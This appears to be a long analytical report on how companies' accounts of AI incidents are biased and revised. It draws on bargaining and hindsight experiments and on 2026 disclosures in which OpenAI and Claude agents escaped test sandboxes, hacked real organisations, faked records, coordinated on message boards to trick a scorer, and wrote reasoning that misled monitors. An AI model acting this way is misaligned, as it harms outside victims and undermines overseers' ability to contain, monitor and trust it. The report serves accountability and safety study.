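An experimenter can separate bias from better information by giving two people the same facts but different interests. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, did this with a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They put 98 business students in pairs, with one student as the plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other as the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Before negotiating, each student predicted what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and stood to gain from an accurate guess. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took.

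The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs predicted an award about $21,800 higher, on average, than the defendants they faced did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. The plaintiffs had no private knowledge that could explain the gap.

The bias seems to enter while people read. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute it to selective evaluation of information. In a related experiment from 1995, participants who learned which side they were on before reading the case settled less often than those who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that experiment and found an effect in the same direction, which they traced entirely to how participants weighed the legal arguments. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and one of their statistical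 analyses favoured no effect at all, though they still counted the replication as a success. The direction of the bias therefore seems better established than its size.

Students who role-play lawsuits may behave differently from professionals whose job is to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, therefore tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which a company proposed a debatable way of doing its accounts, and decided whether the rules allowed it. Half the auditors were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

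The difference is modest and only just statistically significant, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. But the pressure on them was very weak, because the clients were imaginary and the auditors never had to justify a decision to them. The auditors also had good reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

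In a second experiment, Moore and his colleagues varied how agents were paid. They recruited 112 members of the public to play the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent who advised one of them. The agents gave public advice and then a private estimate of the company's value, which only the experimenters would see. They earned a bonus if the private estimate was close to that of a panel of experts, who had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the hope of future business. The type of payment had no significant effect on the private estimates, which were biased even among agents who had nothing to gain from their client's success.

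The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, Moore and colleagues offered agents a bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts'. Of these agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were close enough to win it. The agents who never met their clients were not significantly less biased.

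If these results carry over to AI companies, an engineer who works for the company and knows before reading the logs which conclusion would suit it may write a slanted review, even without share options.

### Warnings, rewards and lists of weaknesses

Rewarding accuracy did not remove the bias in either set of experiments. In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues had told participants about the bias, but this changed neither participants' predictions nor how often they settled. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Training incident reviewers to "be aware of bias" may have the same result.

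One simple exercise that did work was having both sides write down the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. Half the pairs in the 1997 experiment did this. Their predictions differed by an average of $4,700, compared with about $21,800 for the other pairs, and only 4% of them failed to settle. Babcock and colleagues cite other research in which people judged better after arguing against their own view, but acknowledge that their participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted.

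Before drafting an incident review, each author could do the same exercise and list the facts that look worst for the company. In the backup example, writing this list would make it hard to leave out the engineer's warning. Nobody in these experiments was writing a safety report, though, so the benefit is a reasonable guess. Incident reviews usually lack the opponent who, in a lawsuit, will bring up whatever the other side leaves out. Several people also edit a company report and could correct one another's bias, but if they all work for the same company, they probably lean the same way.

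### Hindsight

Reviewers also know how events turned out, and that changes how they see what came before. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiment. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing about the outcome. Four other groups each read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

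Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups of students. In all 24, people who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by about 11 percentage points on average.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they couldn't fully do it.

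Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect in a version of the second experiment.

Hindsight often makes people harsher because it makes a missed warning look obvious, but it can also produce an account that favours its author. Senior managers who review an incident may find it incredible that a junior responder ignored an alert, and blame the responder instead of the system that sent hundreds of similar alerts. A company may sincerely claim that it had always understood a risk, when only a few people had mentioned it along with many other risks. Hindsight is even more comforting after a near miss, because harm that did not happen seems to have been unlikely.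 The author may then write that the safeguards worked, when in fact the company was lucky.

Hindsight bias can also stop a company from learning. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a kind of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they can learn from an event. An engineer who feels that the cause was obvious all along has little reason to ask why nobody acted on it.

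Companies can also complain about hindsight to excuse themselves, and sometimes they will be right. To choose between OpenAI's "could have" and "should have" about the early signals before the Hugging Face break-in, readers would need to see the signals as staff saw them, in their original wording and alongside that week's other alerts. A paraphrase would not be enough, because a writer who knows the outcome is likely to make the warning clearer or fainter than it was.

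### Where the author draws the boundary

Every review has to limit the dates, systems and questions it covers, and an author can usually give a sensible reason for each limit. Engineers start at the alarm because their records start there. They examine the systems they run and leave examination of the launch decision to the people who made it. They publish before finishing the slower parts of the inquiry because customers want answers.

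These limits tend to exclude facts about management decisions. Technical events leave precise, time-stamped records close to the incident, while management decisions are made earlier, often in meetings, by people the engineers don't supervise. A reviewer who follows the best records will therefore write mostly about what the systems did, without intending to protect anyone. OpenAI's table of "Key Technical Events" for the July incident is an example.

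Readers can test a review's scope by checking whether the facts it excludes would make the company look good or bad. A neutral scope should exclude some of both. In the backup example, starting the review on 20 June excludes an ignored warning, a risky launch and a mishandled complaint, but nothing that would have made the company look good. An author who noticed this could move the start to 2 June, or at least tell readers that the review doesn't cover the decision to launch.

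### Sentences without people

The backup account leaves out the vice-president by using the passive voice. It mentions "a faster mode, which had been introduced at customers' request", but not who introduced it. Nouns can also hide who acted, as in "a misconfiguration led to data loss". Authors may write this way out of kindness, since many engineers believe that reviews should not shame individuals. But an author can report a decision without naming the person who made it. "A senior manager switched off the confirmation step to make the agent faster" doesn't identify the manager to anyone outside the company, but it shows readers that the company chose speed over a safeguard.

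Technical language can have a similar effect. Meier describes a study of reports by the directors of 50 Belgian companies, which found that they explained good results in plain terms of cause and effect and bad results in the technical language of accounting. The pattern appeared only at companies with stable results. Software has even more technical language than accounting.

An author writing about an AI incident can leave people out without using the passive voice, because the model can be the subject of the sentence. "The agent deleted the backups" is active, specific and true, but it omits that a vice-president had switched off the step at which a person could have refused the deletion. An author could write a whole report this way, and readers might not notice that it mentions no human decisions. For each thing the model did, readers should ask who gave it the means and who could have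 stopped it.

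## How accounts change between first disclosure and full report

A *provisional account* is one that a company publishes while it is still investigating and expects to revise. Nearly every first disclosure is provisional, whether or not the company labels it so. Publishing early lets other people protect themselves. But readers most want to know why the incident happened, and in the first days the company knows little about that, so it is tempted to guess.

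Three companies published provisional accounts in the second half of July 2026. Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. OpenAI realised that the intruder was a group of its own models. Anthropic then searched its records and discovered that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Each company went public within about a week of finding out and later revised its account.

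### Hugging Face and the unknown attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company reported that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its infrastructure, reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials. It listed its repairs and advised users to replace their access tokens. It was still checking whether the attacker had touched customers' data. It said it didn't know which model had powered the attack, and it did not suggest a motive for the attack.

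On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline, whose summary appears in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). By then the company had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from 9 to 13 July. It could now report that the only customer content the attacker had opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. It also suggested that the motive was to steal the solutions to a test the model was taking, but qualified this with "As far as we were able to infer".

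In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that the public account changed because the evidence changed, and thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty. Dubach also warns that readers can infer too much from a narrow finding. Even if no unauthorised software package went out, the attacker may still have been able to change things. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that its published software was clean, and nobody has shown otherwise. But OpenAI disclosed in August that its agents had modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a code change that never reached a release.

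Hugging Face handled one correction less well. Its timeline left some doubt about whether the agents had also hacked Modal, a cloud computing company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face "quietly updated" the page to clarify that the agents had not hacked Modal and had only got into an unsecured application run by one of its customers. A dated note would have alerted earlier readers that they might have the wrong idea about Modal.

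Hugging Face was the victim, which made restraint easier. Nobody expected it to explain why another company's models had misbehaved.

### OpenAI in July

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, one day after it connected its models to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) called the findings preliminary. It disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but it didn't give dates for these events.

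Parts of the post read like marketing. OpenAI used the title to announce a partnership with Hugging Face to address the incident, and further down invited security teams to apply for access to its models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

In July OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence came straight after a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught that attack itself. In August OpenAI gave the full sequence. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's notice, it had asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm went off about activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected the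 two only on 20 July, through the credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. The July sentence was defensible, because the alarm was internal and the same post credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on its own systems, but it made OpenAI's monitoring sound better than it was.

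Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. A day later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. When Hugging Face published its timeline, which ran to 23 printed pages, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post. Each company had evidence the other lacked. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's bullet points did include a detail Hugging Face had left out, the name of the software whose flaw had let the agents reach the internet.

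The bullet points also contained a reassurance that looks different in light of the August report. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. As far as anyone knows, that is still true. But OpenAI later disclosed that on 19 July another research model, from the same family as its next planned release, Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. That model had different final training and OpenAI didn't intend to release it, so the episode doesn't make the July statement false. But if OpenAI knew about the episode on 28 July, it chose wording narrow enough to exclude it.

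OpenAI's other reassurance was that it had deactivated the prototype behind most of the attack. On 29 July, the day after this statement, staff shut down another version from the same family that they had missed. It may not have been the same model, and it was getting little use. But a company that is still searching should write "we have shut down every copy we have found".

### What OpenAI added in August

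In July, OpenAI described the incident as something that happened during one evaluation. On 5 August, OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison's timeline, based on the talk, traces the incident back to early May, when an agent with an impossible task first tried to get around its restrictions. The events span two months and include a server failure in early July that staff repaired before restarting the tests.

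The talk was full of technical detail, but Willison's timeline includes neither of the warnings that staff received before the failure, in late May and on 27 June. OpenAI disclosed those on 26 August. The public had learned in July and early August what the agents had done, but only now learned that people at OpenAI had seen some of it happening and let it continue. The most embarrassing facts therefore came out last, after most of the headlines, though OpenAI may simply have needed longer to reconstruct what its staff knew, since that takes interviews as well as logs.

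The reported damage to OpenAI itself also grew. The July post mentioned that the models had moved through the company's research environment. By late August, readers knew that agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

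OpenAI's explanation of the motive also changed, though not everywhere. On 21 July it had written that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixed on finding a solution to the test. In its August blog post, OpenAI reported that most of the agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the scoring program would also check how they had got those answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) includes a similar explanation from METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour separately. They said the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

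Yet OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the blog post, still described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Hugging Face had made the same mistake in July, but it had told readers that it was inferring the motive from the logs of an attack on its own systems. OpenAI had said that all the evidence supported this explanation one day after realising that its models were involved.

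By 26 August, Forlini noted, OpenAI had still not published the instructions it gave the agents, and its report, unlike Hugging Face's, contained no code. She also listed the agents' messages to one another as missing, though OpenAI quoted several in the blog post. The instructions matter more, because without them outsiders can't judge how far the agents departed from what OpenAI had asked them to do. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents, so some of the missing material may come out through the courts.

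### Anthropic's three accounts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar incidents on 23 July. Anthropic had found three by the next day and told the affected organisations the following Monday. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In each case, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed and then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then concluded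 that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic followed this with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August and a long assessment of the models' behaviour on 9 September. Several of the company's claims changed during this period.

| Claim | 30 July | 31 August | 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents Anthropic had found | Three | Three | Four |
| Material searched | 141,006 evaluation runs | Adds recent internal evaluations | About 481 million transcripts |
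| Earliest incident | April 2026 | No change | January 2026 |
| Main explanation | "Closer to" an operational failure than misalignment | Operational failure and two alignment problems | Biased reasoning and recklessness, after a failure of isolation |
| What Claude believed | That the targets were part of a simulation | It may have read the evidence so as to keep that belief | Claim withdrawn as too strong |
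| The research model's decision to stop | Consistent with newer models behaving better | Not discussed | Possibly luck |
| Damage by Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | No change | Also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Comparison with other developers | Four differences from OpenAI's incident, mostly in Anthropic's favour | Checks on training may have prevented worse incidents | No named comparison, but stresses that Claude acted alone and hid nothing |

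METR's involvement improved Anthropic's account before METR had reported anything. Anthropic's July search found three incidents. Anthropic described it as covering the runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but it covered only those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had access. In September Anthropic explained that it had relied on a quick automated search, which missed a set of transcripts. It found them in August while preparing material for METR, which had agreed to investigate, and they contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

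Anthropic then searched about 3,400 times as many transcripts as it had in July. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but Anthropic used a Claude model to judge Claude's behaviour, and it had just found that Claude's reasoning could mislead an automated reader. New monitors tested on the old transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

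It is unclear when Anthropic learned of the fourth incident. In the introduction to its September post, Anthropic says it discovered the missed transcripts in August, but doesn't say when it found the incident in them. If it had found the incident by 31 August, it should have mentioned it in that day's post. That post covers only the three incidents from July and a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute had reported after its own tests of Mythos 5.

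### What Claude believed

The biggest change was in the explanation of why the models acted as they did. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the real systems were part of the exercise. It based this on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the targets as simulated, but any model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted. If Claude did believe this, the models had made an understandable mistake, and the main fix was to block internet access.

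By September, Anthropic had tested separate copies of Mythos 5 by showing them each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only about 1% of cases. The model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it mostly explained it away or ignored it.

Anthropic also edited what Mythos 5 had seen in the transcript and restarted it from those points. In one test, which began just before the model committed to publishing the package, it wrote that the internet might be real in about 11% of reruns, rising to 88% when the signs of this were stronger. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, however strong these signs were. It gave up that route completely only when a line of text stated outright that the server was on the public internet. Even then,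 it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in about a fifth of reruns.

A simple mistake about the facts does not easily explain these results. But they don't show that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The reruns also began partway through an attack, so the model may have continued partly because it saw its earlier steps. The July claim went beyond the evidence, and nobody has yet established what Mythos 5 "believed", if that word applies to it.

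The experiments also undermined one of the more hopeful points in the July account. Anthropic had listed its research model's decision to stop among the differences from OpenAI's incident. It had also called the pattern across its three models "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", while warning that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic reran the research model's transcript, the model continued attacking in most cases. Opus 4.7 had looked worst in July because it alone recognised a real target and continued, but in September Anthropic was most worried about the newer Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised it.

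In July, Anthropic listed four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. By September, two of these, that its incidents were mainly operational and that its latest model had stopped, no longer held or were much weaker. The other two still held. Claude had used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, and Anthropic had found its incidents by searching for them, though it started searching because of OpenAI.

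Anthropic corrected itself openly. It quoted the substance of its old claim, explained why it had made it, and wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed". It also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can disagree with its reading. This is much better than the revised statements by xAI and OpenAI in 2025, which left readers to find what had changed themselves.

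Anthropic's excuse, that its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly, is less convincing. This explains why it hadn't run the experiments by 30 July, but not why it made a claim that needed them. The July post itself contained some of the contrary evidence. It reported that Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and that a human in the model's position would probably have realised the package was going to a real registry. Anthropic could have described this behaviour and left the explanation open.

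### Questions from Congress

Meanwhile, members of Congress led by Representative Casar (2026) had written to Anthropic on 10 August to ask for more information. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and on 2 September Casar called the reply "insufficient". According to Casar, Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. It hadn't said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, or whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. It also hadn't said what period and what kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there had been only three incidents.

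A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. Casar had asked the question that would have exposed the weakness of the July search. Anyone reading a count of incidents can ask, without technical knowledge, what the company searched and what it left out. The September post also included other things Casar wanted, among them the results of the experiments and the transcript of one incident. Anthropic had already promised a fuller analysis and an outside review, so it is impossible to tell how much of this it published because of the letter.

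Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, because no outsider could test this without the logs. Anthropic's September tests partly supported the assurance. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Another safeguard, meant to stop dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, would have blocked two of the three. Casar's objection still applies to most of these results, because Anthropic ran the tests itself.

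The September account of Claude's behaviour in 2026 may be incomplete. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, a news agency report published in October, mentions that Anthropic had disclosed a series of unintended actions by Claude against outside organisations, including some US government websites. These may have been less severe than the four incidents, or outside the material that Anthropic searched.

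### The September pause, told three times

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. An agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, contacted an outside chatbot and asked it for help. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

OpenAI's first account of this incident was better than the one it had given in July, because the company named the assumption that had failed and didn't speculate about what the agent believed. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI explains that its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI said the incident "exposed a gap in our controls".

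It also disclosed that an automatic shutdown had failed and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts. If this alert was one of them, staff missed the limit by two hours.

In October OpenAI reported that it had restarted training on the first of the month, without live internet access. It had also used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the few services that still connected its training systems to the outside. They found flaws in "almost every one", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The September account had described a single gap. OpenAI probably did not know then how many others there were, but readers who saw only that account would have underestimated the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet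 access for frontier model training* adds that the agents found ways to break out of the isolated machines meant to contain them.

The emphasis had shifted again by 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) opens by explaining that the company is "pacing" its work, and gives pausing internal training as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. None of this is false, but the opening presents the pause as a sign of the company's caution, whereas the September account described it as a response to a failed safeguard. A reader who starts with the later account will get a more flattering idea of why training stopped. Revision can make an account less candid as well as more accurate, which is a good reason to keep the first version.

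### Speak early or wait?

The best argument for publishing early is Anthropic's response to OpenAI's post of 21 July. The post was incomplete and partly wrong, but within two days it had led Anthropic to search its records and stop its cybersecurity tests. If OpenAI had waited until its report was ready on 26 August, Anthropic might have kept running those tests for another five weeks with the same mistake in the set-up. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they would have remained unaware that someone had their credentials. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

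For all of this, Anthropic needed to know only that models had got out of a supposedly sealed test, not OpenAI's explanation of why its models had misbehaved.

The argument for waiting to explain an incident's causes is that a mistaken early explanation can lead people to fix the wrong thing. Someone who believed in July that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test might have guarded the answers better. That would have done little about agents that already had the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer. Similarly, if the Claude incidents had been mainly operational failures, Anthropic would have had less reason to test its newer models for the same behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that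 a simulation may not predict what they would do on real systems.

Early explanations also seem to favour the company. Most of the later corrections by OpenAI and Anthropic made the company look worse, whereas if haste were the only problem, corrections should help the company about as often as they hurt it. There were exceptions. In September, Anthropic concluded that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package probably belonged to security firms deliberately examining new software, which makes the incident less alarming. Brockman had hinted in July that more than two OpenAI models might have taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the final report names only two.

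This pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because some numbers can hardly change in the company's favour. Investigators who have found three incidents may later find a fourth but will rarely rule one out, and if they keep looking they will usually find more damage. Changes of interpretation are stronger evidence, because Anthropic could just as easily have erred by making its models sound worse than they were. In July it judged that the failure was mainly operational, that Claude's false belief was arguably reasonable, and that the research model's decision to stop was encouraging. All three judgments favoured the company, and it later withdrew or weakened them. They are what one would expect from the experiments on self-serving judgment, but they come from one post and depend on one another, so they don't establish a general rule.

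### Facts first, causes later

A company could avoid much of this by publishing the facts at once and the causes when it has tested them. Anthropic's July post might then have included a passage like this:

> Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during our tests. We found these cases with a quick automated search of 141,006 runs, and we have not yet searched any others. The models often wrote that they thought the targets were simulated, but we do not know whether that is why they attacked. We will publish what we find by 15 September.

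Anthropic could have written all of this on 30 July without having to correct any of it later. It would have been just as useful a warning to other developers but less comforting to customers, which may be why companies seldom write this way.

The rule needs an exception for technical causes that other people must know about to protect themselves. If attackers can use a flaw in widely used software, the vendor should hear about it immediately. OpenAI reported one such flaw to the vendor on 6 July, more than two weeks before it told the public anything. Claims about what a model wanted or believed, or about which part of the company was at fault, can wait.

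Publishing only facts won't remove bias, because a company still chooses which facts to publish. Even a purely factual sentence such as "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally" reflects that choice. A first notice should therefore include the facts that companies are most tempted to leave until later, especially when anyone on staff first saw a sign of trouble. If the company doesn't know yet, it can say that it is still trying to find out. OpenAI didn't address this in its July post, and readers learned only five weeks later that staff had first seen a sign of trouble in late May.

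A company could also use the rule as an excuse never to explain itself. Interest fades after the first headlines, so a company can easily drop a promise to report on causes "in the coming weeks". OpenAI did deliver its technical report 36 days after its first post, but it gave no date for its separate review of how staff had handled the early warnings.

When a first disclosure lists its open questions, readers can check whether the full report answers them. Anthropic wrote in its post of 31 August that it hadn't yet established how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet, whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs, or whether biased reasoning explained why some of them failed to stop. The September post contains at least partial answers to all three questions.

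## What makes an outside investigator independent

Readers who distrust a company's account of its own incident will look for an outside account. Both OpenAI and Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit research group that assesses the risks of AI models, to investigate their incidents of summer 2026. How far readers should rely on such an investigator depends on seven questions, whose answers sometimes conflict.

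1. Who chose the investigator? A company can pick someone whose opinions it already knows.
2. Who pays? An investigator who lives on the company's fees may hesitate to upset it.
3. Who sets the scope, meaning the dates, systems and questions under examination?
4. Which records, people and models can the investigator examine? It also matters whether the investigator can search for records or has to ask for them.
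5. How long does the investigator have?
6. Who controls the text? The company may have a right to comment on drafts, cut passages or stop publication.
7. Will the investigator need the company's goodwill later?

An investigator can meet most of the conditions for independence and still mislead readers because one is missing. Suppose the invented company whose AI agent deleted its customers' backups asks a university engineer to find out why the agent deleted files between 14 and 20 June. The engineer takes no fee and can publish every word, but the company has set the scope. The engineer will accurately report that the agent was short of disk space, but won't mention the warning of 2 June or the vice-president who switched off the confirmation step, because nobody asked about them. Readers will then trust the company's story more, since an outsider has confirmed part of it.

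### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved during the attack on Hugging Face, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

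| Part of independence | Terms at OpenAI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI invited the investigators | Low |
| Money | No fee, but roughly $400,000 of free model use | Fairly high |
| Scope | OpenAI fixed the dates; seven agreed questions about the agents and the test, one of them added by OpenAI | Low |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the main message board and nine researchers; no use of the main model and no direct search of OpenAI's systems | Moderate |
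| Time | Two days planned, six in the end, over three visits | Low, then moderate |
| Wording | OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning | Moderate |
| Future dealings | METR needs developers' cooperation for much of its work | Low |

Funding is the strongest part of METR's independence. METR is funded by donations, and its standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an assessment like this one. It does accept free use of the company's models. Free use can't pay salaries, so it is a weaker temptation than a fee, but the investigators could not have got through the material without it. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, and over the three visits it raised their limit from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute to 400 million.

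### Questions about the agents, none about the staff

OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, gives only that shorter period. OpenAI had a reason for each date. It told the investigators that a model had first gained administrator access to an internal server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. The investigators' terms did not let them check the start date.

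These dates left out the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, including the one that an OpenAI team saw late that month. They also left out the agents' spread through OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both omitted events look bad for OpenAI, and it is hard to think of any the dates left out that would have looked good.

The end date also weakened a finding inside the scope. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so the agents could have altered or deleted messages before then. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those days, so they couldn't check.

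The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last one. It could have shifted blame on to the test's designers, who estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the required route. But the added question seems to have done no harm, because the investigators' answer also covered OpenAI's choices to launch tens of thousands of agents at the same time and to give some of them enough budget to run for days.

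The questions left out of the agreement weakened the investigation more. On 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own description of what such an investigation could cover. The agreement omitted three of those topics: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

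The investigators therefore did not examine what OpenAI's staff knew. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June to let the test continue fell within the period under investigation, but the investigators' questions did not cover it. Wijk and colleagues record that OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July, three days after the server failed, but they could not investigate who had approved it or what that person had heard about the agents. METR and Redwood had no part in checking OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff had missed.

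They also did not check the rest of OpenAI's report. OpenAI read several drafts of their report and drew on their work for its own, but they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The two reports appeared on the same day, so a reader could easily assume that one confirmed the other.

### What more data changed

OpenAI first planned a single visit of two days. It then invited the investigators back twice, and the findings changed each time.

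| Visit | Material | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | A better idea of how agents reasoned about right and wrong; great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Hundreds of agents working on shared projects; faked records in at least 96 transcripts |

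OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much relevant activity the search had missed. During the second visit, they estimated this by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the investigators' transcripts had covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

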